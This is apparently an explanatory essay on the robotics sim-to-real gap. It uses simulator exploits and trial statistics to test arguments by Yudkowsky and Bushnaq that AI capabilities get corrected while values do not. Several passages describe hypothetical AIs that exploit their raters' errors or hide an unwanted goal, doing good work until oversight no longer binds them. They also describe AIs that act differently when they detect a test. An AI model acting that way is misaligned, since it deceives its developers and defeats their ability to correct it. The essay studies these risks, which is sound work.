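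An engineer looking only at the success rate would have seen steady improvement in both cases. Training exploited the grading network's errors just as it exploits a simulator's, and the same training on a real arm would not have removed those errors.

### A solution that fits one machine

A learner can also come to depend on accidental features of the equipment. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to distinguish two electrical signals of different frequencies. He used a chip whose connections a program could rearrange, and he tested the candidates on the chip itself, not in a simulator. After 5,000 generations, one circuit did the job perfectly.

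The circuit worked only at the temperature of Thompson's laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. Some parts of the chip had no connection to the main circuit, so Thompson expected that disabling them would have no effect. The circuit performed worse without them, apparently because it had been using subtle electromagnetic interactions between the parts.

The physics in this experiment was fully accurate and the test result was correct, but the result didn't apply to other chips or other rooms. A policy that learns on one robot could similarly adapt to the looseness of that robot's gearbox or the angle of its camera. Liu and colleagues tested each policy in the setting where it had learned, so their perfect scores don't rule this out.

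The remedy is to vary the hardware and the conditions, much as domain randomisation varies a simulator's settings. Small changes can greatly affect a robot's success rate. In Chua and colleagues' trials, Spot succeeded 58% of the time from one starting position and 33% from another on the same floor.

### How many trials are enough

Even a fair test in the right conditions says little about rare failures. Suppose a robot completes 100 trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

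(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The robot could therefore still fail about 3% of the time, or about 30 times a day if it did 1,000 tasks a day. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. For Liu and colleagues' 50 successes out of 50, the limit is about 6%.

A team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. At six minutes per trial, as in Kadian and colleagues' experiment, that takes 300 hours. If the robot fails even once, the team needs many more trials.

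Simulation can reduce the number of real trials a little. *Physical AI* describes a method called SureSim, which runs some trials both in simulation and in reality to estimate the simulator's bias, then corrects the results of a much larger set of simulated trials. For example, if a policy succeeds in 80% of all simulated trials, but in the paired trials it succeeds 82% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality, the corrected estimate is 80 − (82 − 60) = 58%. The method needs 20% to 25% fewer real trials for similar precision. The correction applies only to the policy and conditions in the paired trials, so engineers have to repeat those trials after any further training.

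Real trials also lose much of their value as evidence if engineers use them to choose the policy. Suppose 20 policies each succeed 90% of the time, and each gets ten trials on the robot. About seven will succeed every time by luck. An engineer who picks one of the seven and reports ten successes out of ten makes the same mistake as one who trusts the highest score in a simulator. *Physical AI* makes the general point that trials used to select a policy can't certify it, so the chosen policy needs a fresh set.

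## Whether capability feedback corrects itself

Engineers usually learned that a simulator was wrong when a robot fell over, missed its target or stopped at a wall. Some people who worry about advanced AI think that failures like these help correct an AI's abilities, but that nothing similar corrects its goals. Robots trained in simulation are a good test of the claim about abilities, because their training signal is often wrong and researchers have recorded what happened when it was.

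### The claim that reality hits back

The best-known version of the claim is point 21 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that questions about what the world is like have close to a single answer. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, "reality hits back", and training adjusts the AI to predict better. Goals have no single answer, because an AI can consistently hold any of a huge number of them without ever making a false prediction.

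Suppose a delivery robot treats ice as if it gripped like concrete. When it slips, the slip is evidence of the mistake. Suppose another robot has a perfect model of ice but gives no weight to the people in its way. It knocks two of them over and arrives on time, as it predicted, so only the people it knocked over can supply evidence that anything is wrong.

Training can also fail to separate AIs with different goals. In a standard toy example, developers want an AI to produce as much diamond as possible, but its goal ends up being to calculate digits of pi. If it predicts that producing diamond now will get it more computing time later, it will do what the developers want throughout training, and its test results will look the same as those of an AI whose goal is to produce diamond.

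Yudkowsky's evidence in the MIRI list is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes. The intelligence that resulted took people to the Moon, but people do not try to have as many descendants as possible. He concludes that once an AI's capabilities start to generalise far beyond its training, they will generalise further than its alignment (its pursuit of the goals its developers intended).

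Bushnaq, a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks, made a more detailed case in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (August 2026). It begins with a point familiar to roboticists, that a training environment is almost never quite what its designers think it is. Labels contain errors, software contains bugs, and learners find strategies that nobody considered. Bushnaq argues that models become capable despite these flaws because being smart helps with almost any task, including cheating a good grading program. A model accidentally trained on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records would be poor at predicting weather but would still know more than before.

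Bushnaq also argues that a capable model can repair its own mistakes after training. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. If it uses an answer based on this rule to model a suspension bridge in a storm, the results will not make sense, and it can trace the error and ignore the rule next time. Suppose instead that training meant to make the model kind also made it want people to depend on it. It may notice this desire too, but whether it tries to change the desire depends on what it already wants. Bushnaq describes physics and logic as a supervisor that no learner can hack or escape, and sees nothing similar for human values.

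"Reality corrects capabilities" could mean that any signal for improving a skill eventually corrects itself, that the world corrects the learner directly, or that the world corrects the people who build the learner. Evidence from robotics supports these three claims to very different degrees.

### A faulty simulator stays faulty

Not every capability signal corrects itself. Practice in a faulty simulator usually strengthens an exploit rather than removing it. When Yu and colleagues trained a robot arm further in simulation, it got much better there and worse in reality. More training in the simulator would not have reversed this, because the policy had accurately learned the simulator's incorrect physics.

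Yudkowsky could fairly answer that a simulator is not reality, but his argument then covers less of AI training than it first seems to. The correction he describes reaches the AI through a loss function, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. The world affects the loss only if the training data come from the world and include the situations that matter. A physics engine's data don't come from the world, and recorded data can leave out important situations. In Singh's audit, networks trained on recordings with no falls wrongly predicted that policies would stay upright.

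In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky makes a complaint about human feedback that also applies to simulators. He writes that people who rate an AI's behaviour make regular, predictable errors, so an AI that learns to get the highest ratings also learns to exploit those errors. A physics engine's contact errors are regular too, which is why learners can find and refine ways to use them. Yudkowsky also objects that developers have no reliable measure of whether an AI's output is aligned. A faulty simulator likewise gives them no reliable measure of whether a robot can walk. During training, then, capability feedback can have the same weakness as feedback on values.

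The robotics evidence is mixed on Bushnaq's point that flawed training still teaches something. Policies that learned to sabotage Ha and Schmidhuber's imagined version of Doom scored slightly below random play in the real game. Yu and colleagues' arm lost skill it had before the extra training. But the navigation policies that had learned to slide along simulated walls still drove a real robot fairly well.

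These policies are small and specialised, while Bushnaq is writing about large general models. A language model might learn persistence or careful planning even from a task with faulty physics, but the Minitaur's policy, which turned twelve numbers into leg positions, had no general reasoning to improve. The robot results therefore show that training on a flawed signal can make a learner worse at its task, though they are weak evidence about whether it would make a general model less capable overall.

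### When reality reaches the learner

Most policies trained in simulation stop learning before they are run on a robot. When the Minitaur robot fell over under its first policy, no program used the fall to update the network. The robot would probably have fallen again if someone had rerun the same policy.

A learner must train on real experience for reality to correct it directly. Liu and colleagues' robot arms did this for narrow tasks such as inserting a USB plug. Janner and colleagues' method can correct a learned simulator in a similar way, because it keeps retraining the simulator's networks on what the latest policy does outside the simulator.

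A policy with memory can also adapt without any change to its network. OpenAI's robot hand inferred its block's size this way, but it could only choose among responses it had learned in simulation. This kind of adaptation can handle a heavier block or a slippery floor if training included something similar. It helps much less with an error that every training simulator shared.

Training in the real world can also teach the wrong lesson, since a camera system can measure success incorrectly and a learner can come to depend on the particular machine it trained on, as Adrian Thompson's circuit did.

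Some mistakes also stop the learning. A robot that breaks its leg on its first jump can't improve on a second until its team repairs or replaces it.

In the MIRI list, most of the danger comes from this limit. Yudkowsky thinks people could figure out how to align a powerful AI if they had unlimited attempts, but he expects the first serious failure to kill everyone. He is writing about alignment, but the same limit applies to skills, because an AI can't learn a task by failing at it in reality if one failure is fatal.

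### People who repair the simulator

People made most of the successful corrections in robotics. After ANYmal fell at its first step, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the simulator's equations for its joints with a network trained on measurements, and then trained new walking policies. The original policy never learned anything about the robot's motors.

The same thing happened with the Minitaur's motors and delays and with the Open Ant's jittering feet. The routine that Seo and colleagues describe is built on such corrections. Reality has therefore corrected capability errors quite reliably in legged robotics, as long as "reality" includes a team of engineers. These corrections depended on four things:

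- contact with reality, through trials or measurements on a real robot;
- failures that people could see and could trace to the simulator;
- trials cheap enough to repeat after each change;
- people who wanted the robot to work.

Researchers often left exploits in place when nobody planned to build the simulated machine. Baker and colleagues left box surfing in their hide-and-seek arena and described it as one of the agents' strategies. Zhang and colleagues reported that their simulated cheetahs could reach absurd speeds, but did not report fixing the bug. These choices were reasonable for research on strategy and on algorithm settings, but they show that an exploit can remain after experts have found it.

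People can sometimes spot an exploit without testing on a real machine because they know enough physics. Karl Sims could see that his swimmers were moving impossibly fast, and Robert Feldt distrusted near-perfect scores that appeared almost at once. This works only if the behaviour looks wrong. A Habitat competition ran with wall sliding switched on, and only a comparison with a real robot showed how badly sliding distorted the rankings.

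People can see a failure and still not fix it if they blame the wrong thing. It was easy to see PhysX throw cans out of their baskets, but the benchmark counted these as policy failures. Zhou and colleagues had to examine individual time steps to find that the physics engine was at fault. A team that trusted the engine might have spent months trying to improve a policy that was already placing the can correctly.

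Testing takes longer when failures are rare. Tan and colleagues ran only nine short trials on the Minitaur for each version of their simulator, which was enough because the bad versions failed obviously. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 can take 300 hours of flawless trials. If engineers needed ten rounds of repairs and ran a full test after each, the tests would take 3,000 hours, or 125 days without a break. Most teams would stop earlier and accept some uncertainty. Correction by people therefore works less well as failures become rarer.

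The last condition is easy to overlook because roboticists nearly always want their robots to work. But the physicists who asked William Punch's team to search for new carbon structures gave up after the second loophole, which left nobody to fix the energy model for that search. An entrant in a competition scored only in simulation could lose by reporting an exploit. Companies that sell AI have strong commercial reasons to find out when a product can't do its job, but weaker reasons to look for unwanted goals that don't affect sales. They do work hard to prevent harmful behaviour that customers or journalists would notice.

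Meeting all four conditions makes a correction possible but doesn't guarantee one. Object handling still transfers less reliably than walking, even though many of its failures are visible and engineers are motivated to fix them.

### Why coding and mathematics may be easier

Developers can check an AI against the real thing more easily in coding and mathematics than in much other work, which may also help explain why AI has advanced faster in those fields. A program that checks proofs during training can check them the same way afterwards, and code that runs in training will usually run on a customer's computer. But an AI that practises on simulated patients, customers or cloth, like a robot trained in a physics engine, may learn some things that work only in the simulation.

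Board games are the extreme case. The rules of Go are the whole game, so a simulated board has no reality gap. Yudkowsky opens the MIRI list with AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of self-play, to argue that AI will not stop at the human level. AlphaZero is good evidence of what a learner can do with unlimited practice in a perfect simulator, but much weaker evidence of how fast it would improve at something nobody can simulate well.

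If the sim-to-real gap explains much of the unevenness in progress, progress should depend more on how easily developers can test against reality and correct the training than on how hard a task seems to people. Legged walking fits this fairly well. The physics of a foot hitting the ground is complicated, but a fall is obvious and trials take seconds. Walking learned in simulation now regularly works on real robots.

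Other explanations are plausible. Models can learn from the huge amounts of code and mathematics on the internet, and right answers in both are often easy to recognise. These effects would be hard to separate, because developers can also generate a lot of training data for tasks with easy, reliable checks. Feedback on code can be flawed too. A program can pass every test and still be insecure or impossible to maintain if the tests never covered those things. Better simulation would not fix this, because the reward is misspecified.

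A reality gap outside coding and mathematics would also matter for Yudkowsky's argument. In the MIRI list, he notes that nobody could let an AI fail a million times at building advanced nanotechnology, so an AI that could build it would have to carry over skills from cheaper and safer training. That would be a sim-to-real transfer across a much wider gap than the Minitaur's. The Minitaur's simulated training transferred to the real robot only after engineers had taken a robot apart, weighed the pieces and timed its sensors.

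However, Yudkowsky's claim that capabilities will outrun alignment applies only once capabilities start to generalise far. He expects this to happen because he thinks general intelligence has a relatively simple core that works in many domains. A network that controls eight motors has no such core. Its failures are evidence that skills learned in simulation don't transfer automatically, but they don't rule out a much more general system transferring its skills with less help.

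### Values get feedback too

Developers also train an AI's values. They ask people to judge its answers, penalise the ones people dislike, and put a lot of work into assembling examples of good conduct. Critics of the "reality hits back" argument conclude that values receive the same kind of correction as skills. If half of a model's training examples reward correct answers and the other half reward acceptable behaviour, training makes the same kind of adjustment to the network for both, and the calculation doesn't inherently give more weight to a wrong sum than to a cruel remark.

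Defenders of a distinction between values and capabilities reply that training gives a model feedback from the loss function, not from the intended value. If a model can raise its ratings by deceiving its raters, training will reward the deception. This is a good reply to anyone who equates ratings with values, but it applies equally to a robot trained in simulation, which gets feedback from the physics engine and not from the real floor. To separate values from capabilities, defenders have to add that a mistaken skill will later face an independent test, such as the Minitaur's first real step, while a mistaken value may not.

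One version of the defence is that an AI with half of the skills it needs will keep failing at tasks that require the other half, which pushes it to learn them, whereas the world puts no such pressure on an AI with half of human values. Critics answer that training can supply this pressure, because feedback becomes more detailed as the learner improves. Once a model has learned not to lie, for example, developers can teach it the rare cases in which a lie would save someone's life. Similarly, a simulated robot learns to stumble forwards before it learns to walk cleanly.

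That answer works as long as people keep grading and can recognise the remaining mistakes. When they stop, nothing continues to push the model's values towards theirs. Skills have an advantage here, because a robot on a wet floor will keep slipping whether or not anyone is grading it. But if the robot's policy is fixed, the slips change nothing until someone uses them to retrain it, so in most of robotics skills also depend on people's continued attention.

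Another criticism is that Yudkowsky's argument treats a training signal too much like a goal. A reward adjusts the network after the learner has acted, and it need not become the learner's goal. If developers penalise a model whenever they catch it lying, it might become honest, learn to lie only when nobody can check, or learn some stranger rule. On this view, training may not produce anything that maximises human ratings, so developers should ask which habits each reward is likely to strengthen rather than whether a perfect maximiser of ratings would be safe.

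Some of the robotics evidence supports this criticism, since an error in the signal had no effect on behaviour that the learner never explored. The simulated cheetahs' reward favoured cartwheels, but one tuning method never produced them because it kept replacing agents that fell. Yu and colleagues trained their SCORE method in the same imperfect simulator as the ordinary method, and it did far better on the real arm because it limited what the arm could try.

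However, a learner can exploit an error without wanting reward. Sims's swimmers had no representation of their score, but selection still made them twitch in ways that exploited an error. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that a flawed signal must produce a learner that seeks out the signal's flaws, but the danger remains, and it grows with the range of behaviour a learner can explore.

Some researchers go further and argue that alignment should generalise better than capabilities. Judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Most people can recognise a good meal, for example, but far fewer can cook one. A capable AI also needs vast knowledge, whereas an aligned one may only need a way to direct that knowledge at the right goal. Training the language model GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while training it further to write good summaries cost only thousands.

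Robots support the claim that judging is easier than doing when the judges are human. Anyone can see that a robot has fallen, but it takes weeks of expert work to stop it from falling. Neural networks such as Cosmos Policy and the graders tested in *CriticHack* have been much less reliable judges. A model that judges ordinary behaviour well could still misjudge the unusual behaviour that a strong learner finds, so the ease of judging is not enough to make alignment generalise.

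### A fall and an unwanted gait

Engineers notice when a robot falls over, but they may not notice when it walks in an unwanted way. Without Fey and colleagues' motor correction, for example, their humanoid could still run but used more torque than it needed. Someone watching it at ordinary speeds might have seen nothing wrong, and the wasted effort showed up only in measurements.

Robots don't have values in the sense that matters for the debate about AI risk. The closest thing in robotics is a misspecified reward, which the table compares with errors in the simulated physics.

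| Source of the error | Easy to notice | Hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated physics | The Minitaur falls at once | A robot fails once in 1,000 attempts |
| Misspecified reward | Sims's creatures topple over when they should walk | An arm hovers between the camera and an object so that it appears to hold it |

Physical errors can stay hidden for a long time, and a bad reward can produce behavior so silly that people spot it immediately. So the difference in visibility between capability errors and value errors is only one of degree.

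Unwanted goals can be harder to detect than failures of capability. If a robot can't do its job, the failure will eventually show in its work, even if that takes thousands of attempts, but an AI with an unwanted goal may do every job well. The AI that wants digits of pi and produces diamond to get them has a reason to do excellent work until it no longer needs its developers' approval. The MIRI list includes the problem of an AI that deliberately changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. A simulated robot with an exploit has no comparable reason to hide it.

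Selection can produce something like concealment without any intention. Charles Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received his test inputs, so faster copiers survived. Keeping some tests out of training is a sensible precaution for values as well as for robots, but it is less reliable if the AI can tell when it is being tested.

Developers' ability to notice problems therefore limits both kinds of correction, however good or bad the training signal was. They can check whether a robot is walking properly from the position of its body. To judge an AI's intentions, they have its behaviour, its explanations and whatever they can work out from its network, but a capable AI could make its behaviour and explanations misleading.

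### Whether an agent would drop an exploit by itself

A fixed policy will keep using an exploit that doesn't work on the real robot. Bushnaq's logarithm example describes a different kind of system, which pursues a goal in the world and changes its method when the method fails. If such an agent controlled the robot arm used by Yu and colleagues, it would strike the table as it did in simulation, see the ball roll away, and try a gentle push. It would make this change without anyone repairing the simulator or retraining it.

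Failure in the real world would correct the agent only if it wanted the ball in the goal. In the faulty simulator, an agent that wanted this would have scored as well as one that had simply come to value striking the table. When the ball escaped in reality, the first agent would treat that as a failure and look for another method, while the second would already have what it wanted. An exploit in training can thus affect what a learner comes to pursue as well as how it pursues it, and reality would correct only the method.

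The agent also has to notice the failure, survive it and have some other method to try. A humanoid that jumps expecting more torque than its legs can produce may be too damaged to try again. The navigation robot that twice walked towards a glass wall could not have corrected itself, because its sensors had not detected the glass. Bushnaq accepts a limit of this kind and says that a model's flaws must be small enough for it to detect what is going wrong.

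Robotics offers little direct evidence on whether agents would do this. OpenAI's robotic hand came closest because it adjusted its movements to the block it was holding, but it had no general ability to diagnose failed movements. Most of the other robots ran policies that could not have changed their approach.

If capable agents do drop exploits unprompted, the asymmetry between skills and goals becomes stronger. Bushnaq compares two things that evolution gave people. Adrenaline helps someone escape from a tiger but can hurt them in a mathematics exam, so they try to calm down because they want to pass. Sexual desire once led reliably to children and now often doesn't, because people use contraception, and most of them see nothing to correct. People fix a reaction when it gets in the way of what they want, but they have no similar reason to bring their desires back into line with evolution.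 An agent could likewise fix its methods without changing its goals.

However, such an agent would drop only the exploits that fail. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a traffic-routing system that finds a security hole in the road network's software. Unlike the false physics a robot might rely on, the hole is real, so using it works and the agent gets no evidence of a mistake. Any correction has to come from people who discover the intrusion and object to it.
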